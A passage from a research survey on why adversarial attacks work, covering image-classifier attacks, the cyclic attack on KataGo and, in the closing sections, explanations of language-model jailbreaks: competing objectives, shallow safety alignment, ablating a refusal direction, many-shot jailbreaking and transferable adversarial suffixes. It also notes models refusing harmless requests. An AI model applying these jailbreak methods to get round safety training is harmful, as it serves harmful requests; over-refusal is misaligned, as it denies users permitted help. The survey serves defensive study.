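- In a real image classifier they had to measure superposition indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rebuild a layer's activity from a long list of features, only a few of them active at a time. These did a better job on robust classifiers, which suggests less superposition but could have another cause.

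*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also reports a conflicting result. Bereska and colleagues counted features differently and found that the number can rise as a network becomes more robust.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, put the account to a harder test, because they derived the attacks from the network's weights and then checked whether a gradient search found the same ones. Their small networks receive evidence for a number of classes, squeeze it into fewer dimensions and have to pick the class with the most evidence. Let W be the matrix that does the squeezing, and let w_s and w_t be the directions for the correct class and the target class. For a change of limited length, the best attack is proportional to

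Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

Attacks found by gradient search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 is perfect agreement. Random directions scored about 0.

The formula also predicts when attacks transfer. If two networks have the same arrangement of class directions, apart from a rotation, the best attack is identical for both. Stevinson and colleagues controlled the arrangement through the training data. When the evidence for each class was unrelated to the rest, every network learned a different arrangement, and 5 percent of attacks transferred. When classes came in pairs that tended to appear together, 33 percent transferred. When they placed all the classes in a ring and made neighbors appear together, every network learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98 percent of attacks transferred.

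Finally, they removed the supposed cause by giving the network one dimension for each class. The network then stored the classes at right angles, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When they kept just one class at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not affect that class's inputs.

The results for image classifiers are much weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common modern design, with a narrow layer just before the output. When the ten CIFAR-10 classes had to share 2 dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect the classes it was not aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 dimensions the correlation fell to 0.16. But according to the survey, robustness was low at every width, even though widening the layer removed most of the measured overlap, so something else must have made the classifiers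 vulnerable. The cause could be superposition in earlier layers, which the main experiments did not measure, or something unrelated. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

The two accounts may be compatible. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, suggests that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack in. The experiment used a small network with 30 strong features and 70 faint ones, which stood in for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70, while ordinary training dropped none of them in some settings. However, the paper's settings almost guaranteed this outcome, because the attack had a length of roughly 1 and could easily overwhelm a faint feature, which never exceeded 0.2.

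### Attacks made of recognizable objects

Other researchers gave up on explaining faint static and looked for attacks that people could understand. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used an image generator, a network that produces pictures. Changing a number inside the generator alters shapes, textures or whole objects in its output, whereas changing single pixels produces static. They searched for changes inside the generator that would produce a patch that made an ImageNet classifier give a chosen wrong label when pasted into a photograph.

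Each patch covered a sixteenth of the photograph. The search tested it on many photographs in random positions, so a patch that worked in only one place scored badly. The search also favored patches that looked realistic and resembled a definite class other than the target, because a patch that is classified as a fly when it looks like a fly reveals no mistake. Many of the resulting patches fooled the classifier on most photographs, though this depended heavily on the target class. Real pictures of the target class, pasted in the same way, produced an average confidence of only about 0.2 percent. Some patches still worked after the researchers printed and photographed them.

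One patch that made the classifier mistake bees for flies visibly contained colored circles, while an ordinary pixel-level patch made for the same purpose showed only fine-grained, meaningless patterns. Casper and colleagues guessed from the circles that other objects with colored circles would have the same effect, so they pasted a photograph of a traffic light next to a bee. The traffic light changed the classifier's answer from bee, with 55 percent confidence, to fly, with 97 percent confidence.

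This is a copy/paste attack, in which one natural image placed inside another causes a mistake. It is a better test than the patch itself because the traffic light did not come from a search. A patch produced by a search may look like colored circles but work through a hidden pattern in its pixels.

People had to find the first copy/paste attacks by trial and error. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the process with a method called SNAFUE:

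1. Generate ten artificial patches that make one class look like another to the classifier.
2. Record how the classifier's second-to-last layer responds to these patches and to about 265,000 natural images.
3. Keep the 300 natural images whose responses are most similar to those of the patches. Leave out any image for which the target class is among the classifier's ten best guesses.
4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs at random positions and keep the ten that raise the classifier's confidence in the target class most.

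The researchers knew of nine copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers, and the method found working versions of all nine. They then ran it on 5,000 pairs of classes, matching each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five that the classifier most often confused with it. Many of the results are easy to put into words. For example, cats make the classifier label envelopes as cartons, and parallel lines make it label images as spatulas.

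The success rates are modest. Of the 50,000 natural images the method selected, 6.9 percent worked on at least half of the photographs. For comparison, the researchers cut pieces out of photographs of the target class and screened them the same way, and 10.4 percent of those met the same threshold. The best image for each pair met it in 963 of 5,000 pairs.

The method mostly failed between unrelated classes. The researchers tried to make ten kinds of clothing look like ten kinds of traffic-related objects, since a vehicle that misreads clothing might miss a pedestrian. The artificial patches usually worked on more than half of the photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural images did. Casper and colleagues could not tell whether such attacks are rare or their search failed to find them. Another possible explanation is that the artificial patches worked partly because of patterns that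 people do not notice, a problem the natural images were meant to avoid.

### Planted trojans with known answers

People can misinterpret an attack, and when the flaw is accidental, there is no known answer to check their interpretation against. A companion study, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), avoided this problem by deliberately training trojans into a classifier. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a model give a chosen wrong answer whenever a particular trigger appears. People then used interpretability tools to try to identify the triggers. Because the researchers knew the triggers, they could mark each answer right or wrong.

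Casper and colleagues summarize a comparison of SNAFUE with eight other tools that generate or search for revealing images. SNAFUE and the artificial patches from 2021 helped people most, and combinations of tools helped more than any single tool. This comparison is stronger evidence than a set of plausible examples, because a tool that produced convincing but false explanations would have scored badly.

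Finding a planted trojan is still easier than finding an unknown flaw. The natural images that SNAFUE searched included four trojan triggers, so the answers for those trojans were already among the candidates. A planted trojan is also a single rule that somebody deliberately trained into the model, while an accidental weakness may not come down to one object that a person can name.

### What a claimed mechanism has to predict

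When an attack transfers between models, that is evidence that the models have something in common. In the networks Stevinson and colleagues studied, the training data had forced the same arrangement of directions on all of them. In other cases, the models could share a useful pattern learned from the data or a design flaw, and we can't tell which from the transfer rate alone.

A readable attack suggests a hypothesis about one model. Casper and colleagues attribute the cats and cartons to a bias in the training photographs, and the spatulas to the way this classifier happens to represent pictures. If they are right, the cats should also fool other classifiers trained on ImageNet, while the parallel lines might not. Running the same images through a few more classifiers would be an easy way to check.

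Even an attack that people can describe and that transfers does not show why the classifier fails. Showing that requires changing the supposed cause and checking whether the failures change as the explanation predicts. The traffic light test did this by changing the input, because the idea about colored circles predicted the effect of a new picture. A stricter test would change the model. Suppose adding a cat makes the classifier label an envelope as a carton because the training photographs often show cats in boxes. Retraining without those photographs should then stop this attack and leave unrelated attacks working. If every attack became weaker, the retraining might have made the classifier more robust in general, and the result would be only weak evidence for the explanation. Training the classifier on the attack images with correct labels might also stop the attack, but it would not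 show what had caused it.

Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images meets this standard, because the network was robust until it memorized the wrong labels. So does the experiment in which small networks lost their adversarial examples when each class got its own dimension. For real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues came closest, since they changed only the training pictures and obtained a more robust classifier. But they used an adversarially trained network to select what to keep, so they could not say which features they had removed. Gorton and Lewis could not run the matching experiment for superposition, because they had no method for reducing it directly in a real network.

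## The cyclic attack on superhuman Go programs

Go programs from different teams share a weakness that people can describe and exploit by hand. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) worked out how to exploit it by training an opponent to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to beat. It plays far better than any human, and an attacker can only place stones or pass, like any other player. KataGo had also learned by playing against itself, which should have exposed the easy exploits.

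### Capture and living groups

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones of one color connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty. A single stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, so it takes four enemy stones to capture it.

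A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but a stone placed in one eye has no liberties while the other is open. Players call a group alive if the opponent cannot capture it, and dead if its owner cannot save it. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. The network suggests moves for a position and estimates the chance of winning. The search follows these moves several turns ahead and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Each position it examines counts as a visit, so more visits usually mean a better move. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo was already superhuman at 128 visits per move.

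### Training an opponent for one program

The attacking program, or adversary, started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary search assumes that the opponent chooses moves the way the searching program does. This requires what Wang and colleagues call gray-box access, in which the attacker can run the victim's network on any position but cannot read its weights.

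An untrained adversary would lose every game against full-strength KataGo, so training began against an early, weak version. Once the adversary won often enough, it moved on to later versions and then to versions that searched more.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It exploited the scoring rules. At the end of a game, human players agree which stones are dead and remove them. Under the computer rules that KataGo trained with, dead stones stay on the board, and a player gets no points for an empty area that contains enemy stones. The adversary secured one corner and left stray stones in KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo then passed, with an estimated winning chance above 99.5 percent, and the adversary won by passing too, which ended the game.

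Wang and colleagues patched KataGo with a fixed rule that stopped it from passing while the outcome could still change. The original adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. But when they repeated the training against the patched program, the new adversary found a different exploit, the cyclic attack, which also worked without the patch. It won 97 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. At ten million visits, which take a high-end home computer over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. Training it took 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

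The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about novice level. It beats KataGo only because KataGo makes a particular mistake.

### How the attack unfolds

The adversary places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a closed ring, or cycle, which gives the attack its name. The adversary then encircles the ring and captures it.

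In one game that Wang and colleagues analyzed, the adversary set up the inner group at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a person with a few months' experience might find. In such games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

More search helps KataGo but does not fully protect it from the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, selected ten positions in which KataGo had made a move that lost a won game at 1,600 visits. At 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. The researchers then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move. It still chose a losing move in all five after a billion visits.

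### The same ring against other programs

Pelrine learned the attack from the game records and carried it out without a computer's help. The attacker sets up an inner group, lures the program into surrounding it, surrounds the program's ring of stones in turn, and makes the ring's capture certain before the program defends. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

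The trained adversary did worse against programs it had not played in training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 percent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 percent). Its search still used KataGo's network to predict their moves, so its predictions were often wrong. Even these few wins are notable, because the best human players almost never beat either program and this adversary loses to amateurs.

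The programs have more in common than the low win rates suggest. Pelrine beat Leela Zero by hand at 100,000 visits, and other people have used the ring against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. David Wu, who created KataGo, entered ring positions into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and reported in a comment on the 2023 forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that all three badly misjudged them. The particular sequence of moves transfers poorly, but the underlying error seems to be present in every program that people have checked. An automatic transfer test alone would have missed most of this, because a person who understood the attack had to adapt it to each program.

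Wu wrote in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go* that he had found other networks that played such groups badly a couple of years before, and that the adversary was the first program built to steer games toward them.

### Counting liberties around a loop

Wu's explanation starts from the design of KataGo's network, which is convolutional: in each layer, every point on the board exchanges information only with its immediate neighbors. To count the liberties of a large group, the network has to relay numbers from stone to stone. If a stone has one liberty of its own and its eastern neighbor relays a count of three from farther east, the stone passes a count of four to its western neighbor.

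In a group shaped like a line or a tree, each message reaches an end and the total is correct. In a ring, the messages can keep circulating, so that the network counts the same liberties again. It might then count 12 or 18 liberties for a ring that has six, and judge the ring to be in no danger. A correct method would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn such a method. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common and don't cause this error.

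Another commenter doubted that this explanation was complete, because KataGo correctly evaluates simpler positions in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that those positions contain no large ring. When he edited misjudged positions to break the ring but keep the inner group surrounded, KataGo evaluated them correctly.

Wang and colleagues made similar edits and looked inside the network. They changed the color of a single stone, which broke the ring without affecting the best move or which groups were alive. The network's internal signals stayed fairly similar up to layer 25. Layer 26 has 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board, and two or three of them changed strongly across the whole board. Changing another stone when the ring was already broken had no such effect. The same channels had changed after KataGo trained on ring positions.

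This evidence ties the error to the ring itself, but it does not show that the network counts liberties as Wu describes. Other measurements began to differ around layer 21, so the channels in layer 26 may reflect an earlier mistake. Wu said he was over 70 percent confident in the broad explanation, that the network is convolutional and had too few examples of rings, but he called the details unconfirmed.

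### What robustness means for a Go program

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to remove the weakness. First they had to define success, because robustness to small changes has no obvious equivalent in Go, and any program loses to a sufficiently strong one. They used three definitions:

- **Human robustness.** A program has it if there is no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill could take over some of its decisions and consistently and deliberately get a much better result.
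- **Training-compute robustness.** This is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games, using no more computation per move than the program does. As with robust accuracy, researchers can find only an upper bound. For an adversary that wins half its games, the bound is never higher than the cost of training the program itself, since a copy would win half.
- **Inference-compute robustness.** This is how quickly the program's results against an adversary improve when it searches more. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues measured how quickly more search helps a program against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search.

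The first definition distinguishes ordinary defeats from the mistakes that make the cyclic attack strange. It sets a low bar here because even an amateur can stop the attack by capturing the inner group before the attacker captures the ring.

### Training on rings

Wu had already begun the simplest defense in December 2022, when he started 0.08 percent of KataGo's practice games from positions that contained rings. He had chosen the positions by hand and added pairs of nearly identical groups with different numbers of liberties or eyes. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary, which had won nearly every game, won none of 400 against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

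Tseng and colleagues again attacked later versions of KataGo. They adapted the attack and raised the adversary's win rate from 0 back up to 92 percent, with 8 percent of the computation used to train the defended program. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training data, and one ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 percent to 3 percent. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built larger, oblong rings and won 75 percent of its games.

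They also found an exploit without a ring, the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a dead enemy group comes back to life. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, Wu reported that the network's predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the rule. He guessed that the network had overgeneralized from similar shapes in which the rule makes no difference. The attack won 91 percent of games at 512 visits but did much worse against deeper search, because the mistake shows up within two or three moves.

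The second defense automated the cycle of attack and repair. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained the adversary against the new KataGo, and did this nine times. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its practice games against the adversary and the rest against itself. KataGo soon won more than 95 percent of games at 256 visits against each new adversary it trained on, and it usually still beat the earlier ones. But the last adversary, which KataGo had not trained on, beat the final version of KataGo in up to 90 percent of games. All nine adversaries used rings, which differed in size, position and inner group in ways that hardly matter to a human defender.

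The table gives results from Tseng and colleagues for the original program and the three defenses. They estimate that KataGo took more compute to train than Wang and colleagues did, so the original adversary's training compute is listed here as 10 percent of KataGo's instead of 14 percent.

| Program under attack | Adversary's training compute, relative to the program's | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
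| KataGo without a defense, 2022 | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 467% | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The defenses made attacks harder. A new adversary, trained without access to the intermediate versions, beat the nine-round program in 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. This is weak evidence of safety, though, because progress in training an adversary is hard to predict. The original adversary had improved little for a few hundred days of computing time on a single chip before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The nine-round program was also slightly weaker at ordinary Go, losing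 66 percent of its games against the undefended KataGo.

### Testing the convolutional explanation

If convolution caused the error, a program without it should judge rings correctly. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the board within one layer. They trained this program from scratch on its own games. It reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals.

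The transformer also lost to the cyclic attack. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand and found it the easiest of the defended programs to attack. The computation used to train the adversary looks high in the table because the transformer took little computation to train and the adversary's total includes training the original adversary. The further training alone used less computation than training the transformer.

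Tseng and colleagues also built a ring on an 11-by-11 board, where seeing the whole board should be easy. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9 percent. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7 percent.

This test depended on people being able to recognize the attack. If the adversary had won with unintelligible moves, Tseng and colleagues would have learned only that a transformer can be beaten too. Because anyone who knows Go can see the ring, they could tell that the transformer was making the same mistake, and they concluded that convolution was not the cause. They did not rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would avoid the mistake.

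### Self-play and rare positions

Tseng and colleagues then suspected that self-play caused the weakness, since a program that meets only copies of itself may settle on a way of judging groups that neither side ever challenges. But Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks without self-play, on a million games between strong human players. They then had the original adversary play both networks from 24 positions that already contained rings. A plain convolutional network lost 70.4 percent of the games, and a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers lost 23.9 percent.

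The error therefore does not require self-play either. The more likely cause is the rarity of large rings in both kinds of training data, which was the other half of Wu's explanation. Architecture may still affect how severe the error is, as the mixed network's better result suggests. But Ju and colleagues did not train an adversary against the mixed network, and the defended versions of KataGo had also looked safe until someone trained adversaries against them.

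The rarity of rings does not fully explain why KataGo kept failing after it had trained on so many of them. In his comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu attributes the failures to the enormous variety of fights around rings. The ring can be large or small, with or without an eye, and racing to capture a neighboring group or not. The inner group can be alive, dead or undecided. Self-play covers the equivalent variety in ordinary fights, but the network does not carry enough of that knowledge over to rings. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring. If it had learned a generally correct way to count around a loop, the new variants of the attack should have failed too.

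### Robustness to rings as a milestone

Defending against every cyclic attack would be a clear intermediate milestone. Win rates measure progress, and an expert can tell from a game whether a ring of stones decided it. Any legal move is allowed, so there is no dispute about whether an attack is valid, as there is when an altered photograph may no longer fit its label. Amateurs already meet this standard, so it is achievable, and nothing about Go forces a program to play worse to meet it.

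Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes much less computation than finding one. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. But a defender who wants to cover the whole class of attacks has to find many of them, which reduces this advantage. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose generating varied attacks with less computation, training against a diverse population of opponents, and building programs that keep learning while under attack.

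Knowing the mechanism might also allow a more direct repair. Go programs used to misread ladders, which are long chases that run diagonally across the board. KataGo's developers solved this by giving the network the output of a hand-written ladder calculation. Wang and colleagues point out that such a repair works only if people know about the flaw and can program the answer. People know about rings, but a program that judged them correctly would have to resolve all the kinds of fight that Wu lists.

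A special rule for rings could reach the milestone and still leave KataGo open to the gift attack. Researchers would learn more if a program trained on some kinds of ring could withstand new adversaries that use other kinds, because the defenses so far have failed to generalize in this way.

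## Explanations of jailbreaks and the defenses built on them

KataGo's developers knew what the cyclic attack looked like, but training the program on examples of it did not protect it from new versions. Jailbreaks raise the same problem for language models. People write many of them in ordinary language, so they are easy to describe, and one wording often works for many harmful requests. In 2023 and 2024, several groups proposed explanations of why jailbreaks work, and most of the explanations suggested a defense.

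### Conflicts between stages of training

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developer first trains it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two problems with this kind of training.

The first problem is competing objectives. A prompt can be worded so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing a text in a very improbable way. The rest of the model's training discouraged both, so the model may answer instead. The second problem is mismatched generalization. Safety training covers much less varied text than the first stage of training, so a model can understand some requests that it never learned to refuse, such as requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding computer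 files as letters and digits.

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. GPT-4 answered only one when asked directly. To test competing objectives, they compared each attack with a near copy that lacked the supposed cause. A prompt telling GPT-4 to open its answer agreeably worked on 7 requests, compared with 2 when the opening was neutral. Rules discouraging the usual refusal language worked on 8, and the opposite rules worked on none. On Anthropic's Claude v1.3, neither the agreeable nor the neutral opening worked on any request.

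Outsiders could not retrain GPT-4 or Claude, so these comparisons changed only the prompt, and Wei and colleagues describe their evidence as indirect. Their explanation also predicts that larger models will not become safe just by being larger, because competing objectives come from what training rewards, and a more capable model understands more kinds of request that safety training missed. GPT-4 could understand Base64 requests, which GPT-3.5 Turbo usually could not, and it answered 34 percent of them.

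The explanation also predicts that training a model against particular attacks will leave others open. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. A popular role-play jailbreak worked on 75 percent of the 32 requests with GPT-4 but on none with Claude, which refused even a harmless request presented the same way. But for every request, at least one of 28 attack methods succeeded against each model. On 317 new requests, the three best methods together succeeded 96 percent of the time against GPT-4 and 99 percent against Claude.

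The weakness of this explanation is its breadth. Almost any successful jailbreak fits one of the two categories afterward, but neither category can be used to predict which unfamiliar request will get through. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the reasons for these failures "insufficiently understood" and tried to make the two categories more precise. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalization by combining attack techniques that a model resists one at a time. Success with such combinations would be consistent with mismatched generalization, but also with most other explanations, since the effects of two partial attacks can add up.

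### Safety training that affects only the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed a narrower explanation, which is that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. They compared chat models with the versions that had not yet had safety training. For each position in a harmful answer, they measured how much the two models' predictions of the next token differed:

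D = Σ p(t) · log(p(t)/q(t)), summed over every possible token t

Here p(t) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives token t, and q(t) is the probability that the earlier version gives it. D is zero where the two models agree. If safety training raises the probability of a refusing word from 20 to 99 percent, and a single alternative makes up the rest, D is about 1.5. In Meta's Llama-2 and Google's Gemma, D was high for the first few tokens of the harmful answers and much lower after that.

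A model can look safe with changes only at the start. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

P(h | x) = P(first token | x) · P(rest of h | x, first token)

If training makes the first token of an answer very unlikely, the whole answer becomes rare, even if the probability of the rest given that token stays at 1. In that case, the model will still complete the answer once the first token is in place.

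This shortcut works well even in models without safety training. The version of Llama-2 without it gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of 330 harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues started the model's answers with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the phrase. The model had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal.

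They also suggest why training does not go deeper. People who write example answers have no reason to write one that starts harmful and then turns into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards or penalizes answers the model itself produces. A model that nearly always refuses from the first word rarely produces a harmful beginning, so it rarely receives a penalty for continuing one.

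If this explanation is right, a model should become unsafe when its answer begins in some other way. In the Llama-2 chat model, attack success rose to 42 percent when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, and to 57 percent with the first forty. A little further training on harmful examples also undid the safety training and changed the first few tokens most.

Qi and colleagues then changed the supposed cause by training the chat model further on 256 artificial examples in which an answer starts out harmful and switches to a refusal. The table gives attack success rates before and after this training.

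| Type of attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Five tokens of a harmful answer already in place | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forty tokens already in place | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varying how the model samples its words, first set of requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varying how the model samples its words, second set | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Optimized suffixes, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized suffixes, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |

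The training only slightly reduced the model's general usefulness. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model, as scored by a judge, fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

This is better evidence than a comparison of prompts because changing the model affected the attacks roughly as predicted. Attacks that work only by getting past the first few tokens nearly stopped working. Optimized suffixes, strings of text that a computer search adds to a request, lost only about 50 to 70 percent of their success, so they probably also exploit something else. But the results come from one small model and existing attacks. An attacker who knew about the deeper training could look for an attack that keeps working further into the answer.

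A second defense applies the idea to fine-tuning, which is further training that a customer requests for a particular purpose. Qi and colleagues limited how far fine-tuning could change the first five tokens of the model's answers. With this limit, Llama-2 gave harmful answers 4.6 percent of the time after training on harmful examples, compared with 88.9 percent without it. The model still learned most ordinary tasks about as well. This could help a company that runs the fine-tuning itself, but somebody with their own copy of the weights can leave the limit out.

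*ShallowDefend* (2026) builds on the finding that safety training works mainly at the start of an answer. It has the model begin by assessing the request and recording a decision, which then controls the rest of the answer. The changes from training are spread over the whole assessment and are largest around the decision, but only attacks designed against this decision step can show whether it is harder to get around than a refusing phrase.

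### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for how a model represents refusal internally. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Arditi and colleagues averaged these points over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones. The direction from the harmless average to the harmful average was their candidate direction for refusal.

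"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" describes tests on 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. In each model, a single direction in the internal activity controlled refusal. Erasing the activity along this direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous". Erasing the direction made little difference on most tests of general ability, although scores on a test of truthfulness fell consistently.

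These experiments show that the direction can control refusal, because changing it changed the behavior, but they don't show that nothing else matters. With the direction removed, the largest Llama-2 model complied with 62.9 percent of harmful requests when it ran without its developer's default instructions, which include safety guidelines, and 4.4 percent when it ran with them. Alibaba's Qwen models showed almost no such difference. Something other than the direction was evidently still keeping Llama-2 from complying.

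Later studies have complicated this picture. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, reviews two from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those made for safety and those made because a question was unclear. Each kind had its own direction, but pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The researchers attribute this to a shared core of refusal features, plus others that shape how the model words its refusal.

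The claim of a single direction has therefore not held up well, but the basic finding has. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts a refusal direction in the same way from two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and uses it to study why they sometimes fail to refuse. The finding has been more useful for attack than for defense, since anyone with a model's weights can remove the direction, which Arditi and colleagues presented as a new kind of jailbreak. People who can only send prompts cannot do this.

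### Learning from examples in a long prompt

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that models can learn harmful behavior the same way. On several tasks, Claude 2.0 never gave harmful responses when the prompt contained 5 examples of an assistant giving them, but did so consistently with 256. Such attacks became practical when the longest prompts that models accept grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023 and early 2024.

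The effect follows a power law. If n is the number of examples, then on average

−log P(harmful response) = C · n^(−α) + K

A smaller value on the left means the harmful response is more likely. C sets how hard the attack is at the start, α sets how quickly the model learns from the examples, and K is a floor that more examples cannot lower.

The formula shows which defenses delay the attack and which stop it. Suppose K is zero and α is 0.5. A defense that doubles C forces the attacker to use four times as many examples, but the attack still works if the prompt can be long enough. Lowering α to zero would make extra examples useless, and raising K would limit the effect of the examples, however many the attacker used.

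Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised C and left α about the same. They then trained models specifically to respond harmlessly to attacks with up to ten examples, once by imitation and once by reinforcement learning. Again C rose and α barely changed. Someone who tested the trained models only on short attacks would have concluded that the defense worked.

The same kind of law describes how models learn harmless tasks from examples, such as answering trivia questions. This suggests that the attack works through ordinary in-context learning, which would make it hard to prevent without making the model less useful. Larger models also had a higher α on many tasks, so they needed fewer examples. However, different processes can produce similar curves, so the shared law doesn't prove a shared mechanism. Anil and colleagues found two simple mechanisms that would each produce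 such a law, and left it to others to find out whether real models use either.

This explanation makes the most exact predictions of any here, but the most effective defense in the paper didn't come from the formula. Adding a written warning before and after the prompt cut the success rate of a 205-example attack from 61 to 2 percent. Adding examples of refusals, which uses in-context learning against the attack, only cut it to 54 percent. Anil and colleagues did not measure how the warning affected ordinary use, and they tested it against attacks that weren't designed to get around it.

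### Suffixes that transfer but make no sense

The attacks in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) are much closer to the altered cat picture. They use a search guided by gradients to find a string of text to add after a harmful request. The string usually looks like nonsense, but the same one can work for many requests and on several models.

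Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes using small open models and tested them on commercial ones, with 388 harmful requests that they had not used in the search. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of a few suffixes worked. The success rate was 86.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 66.0 percent for Google's PaLM-2 and 46.9 percent for GPT-4, but only 2.1 percent for Claude 2. Without a suffix, GPT-4 complied with 8 percent of the requests and the other models with less than 2 percent.

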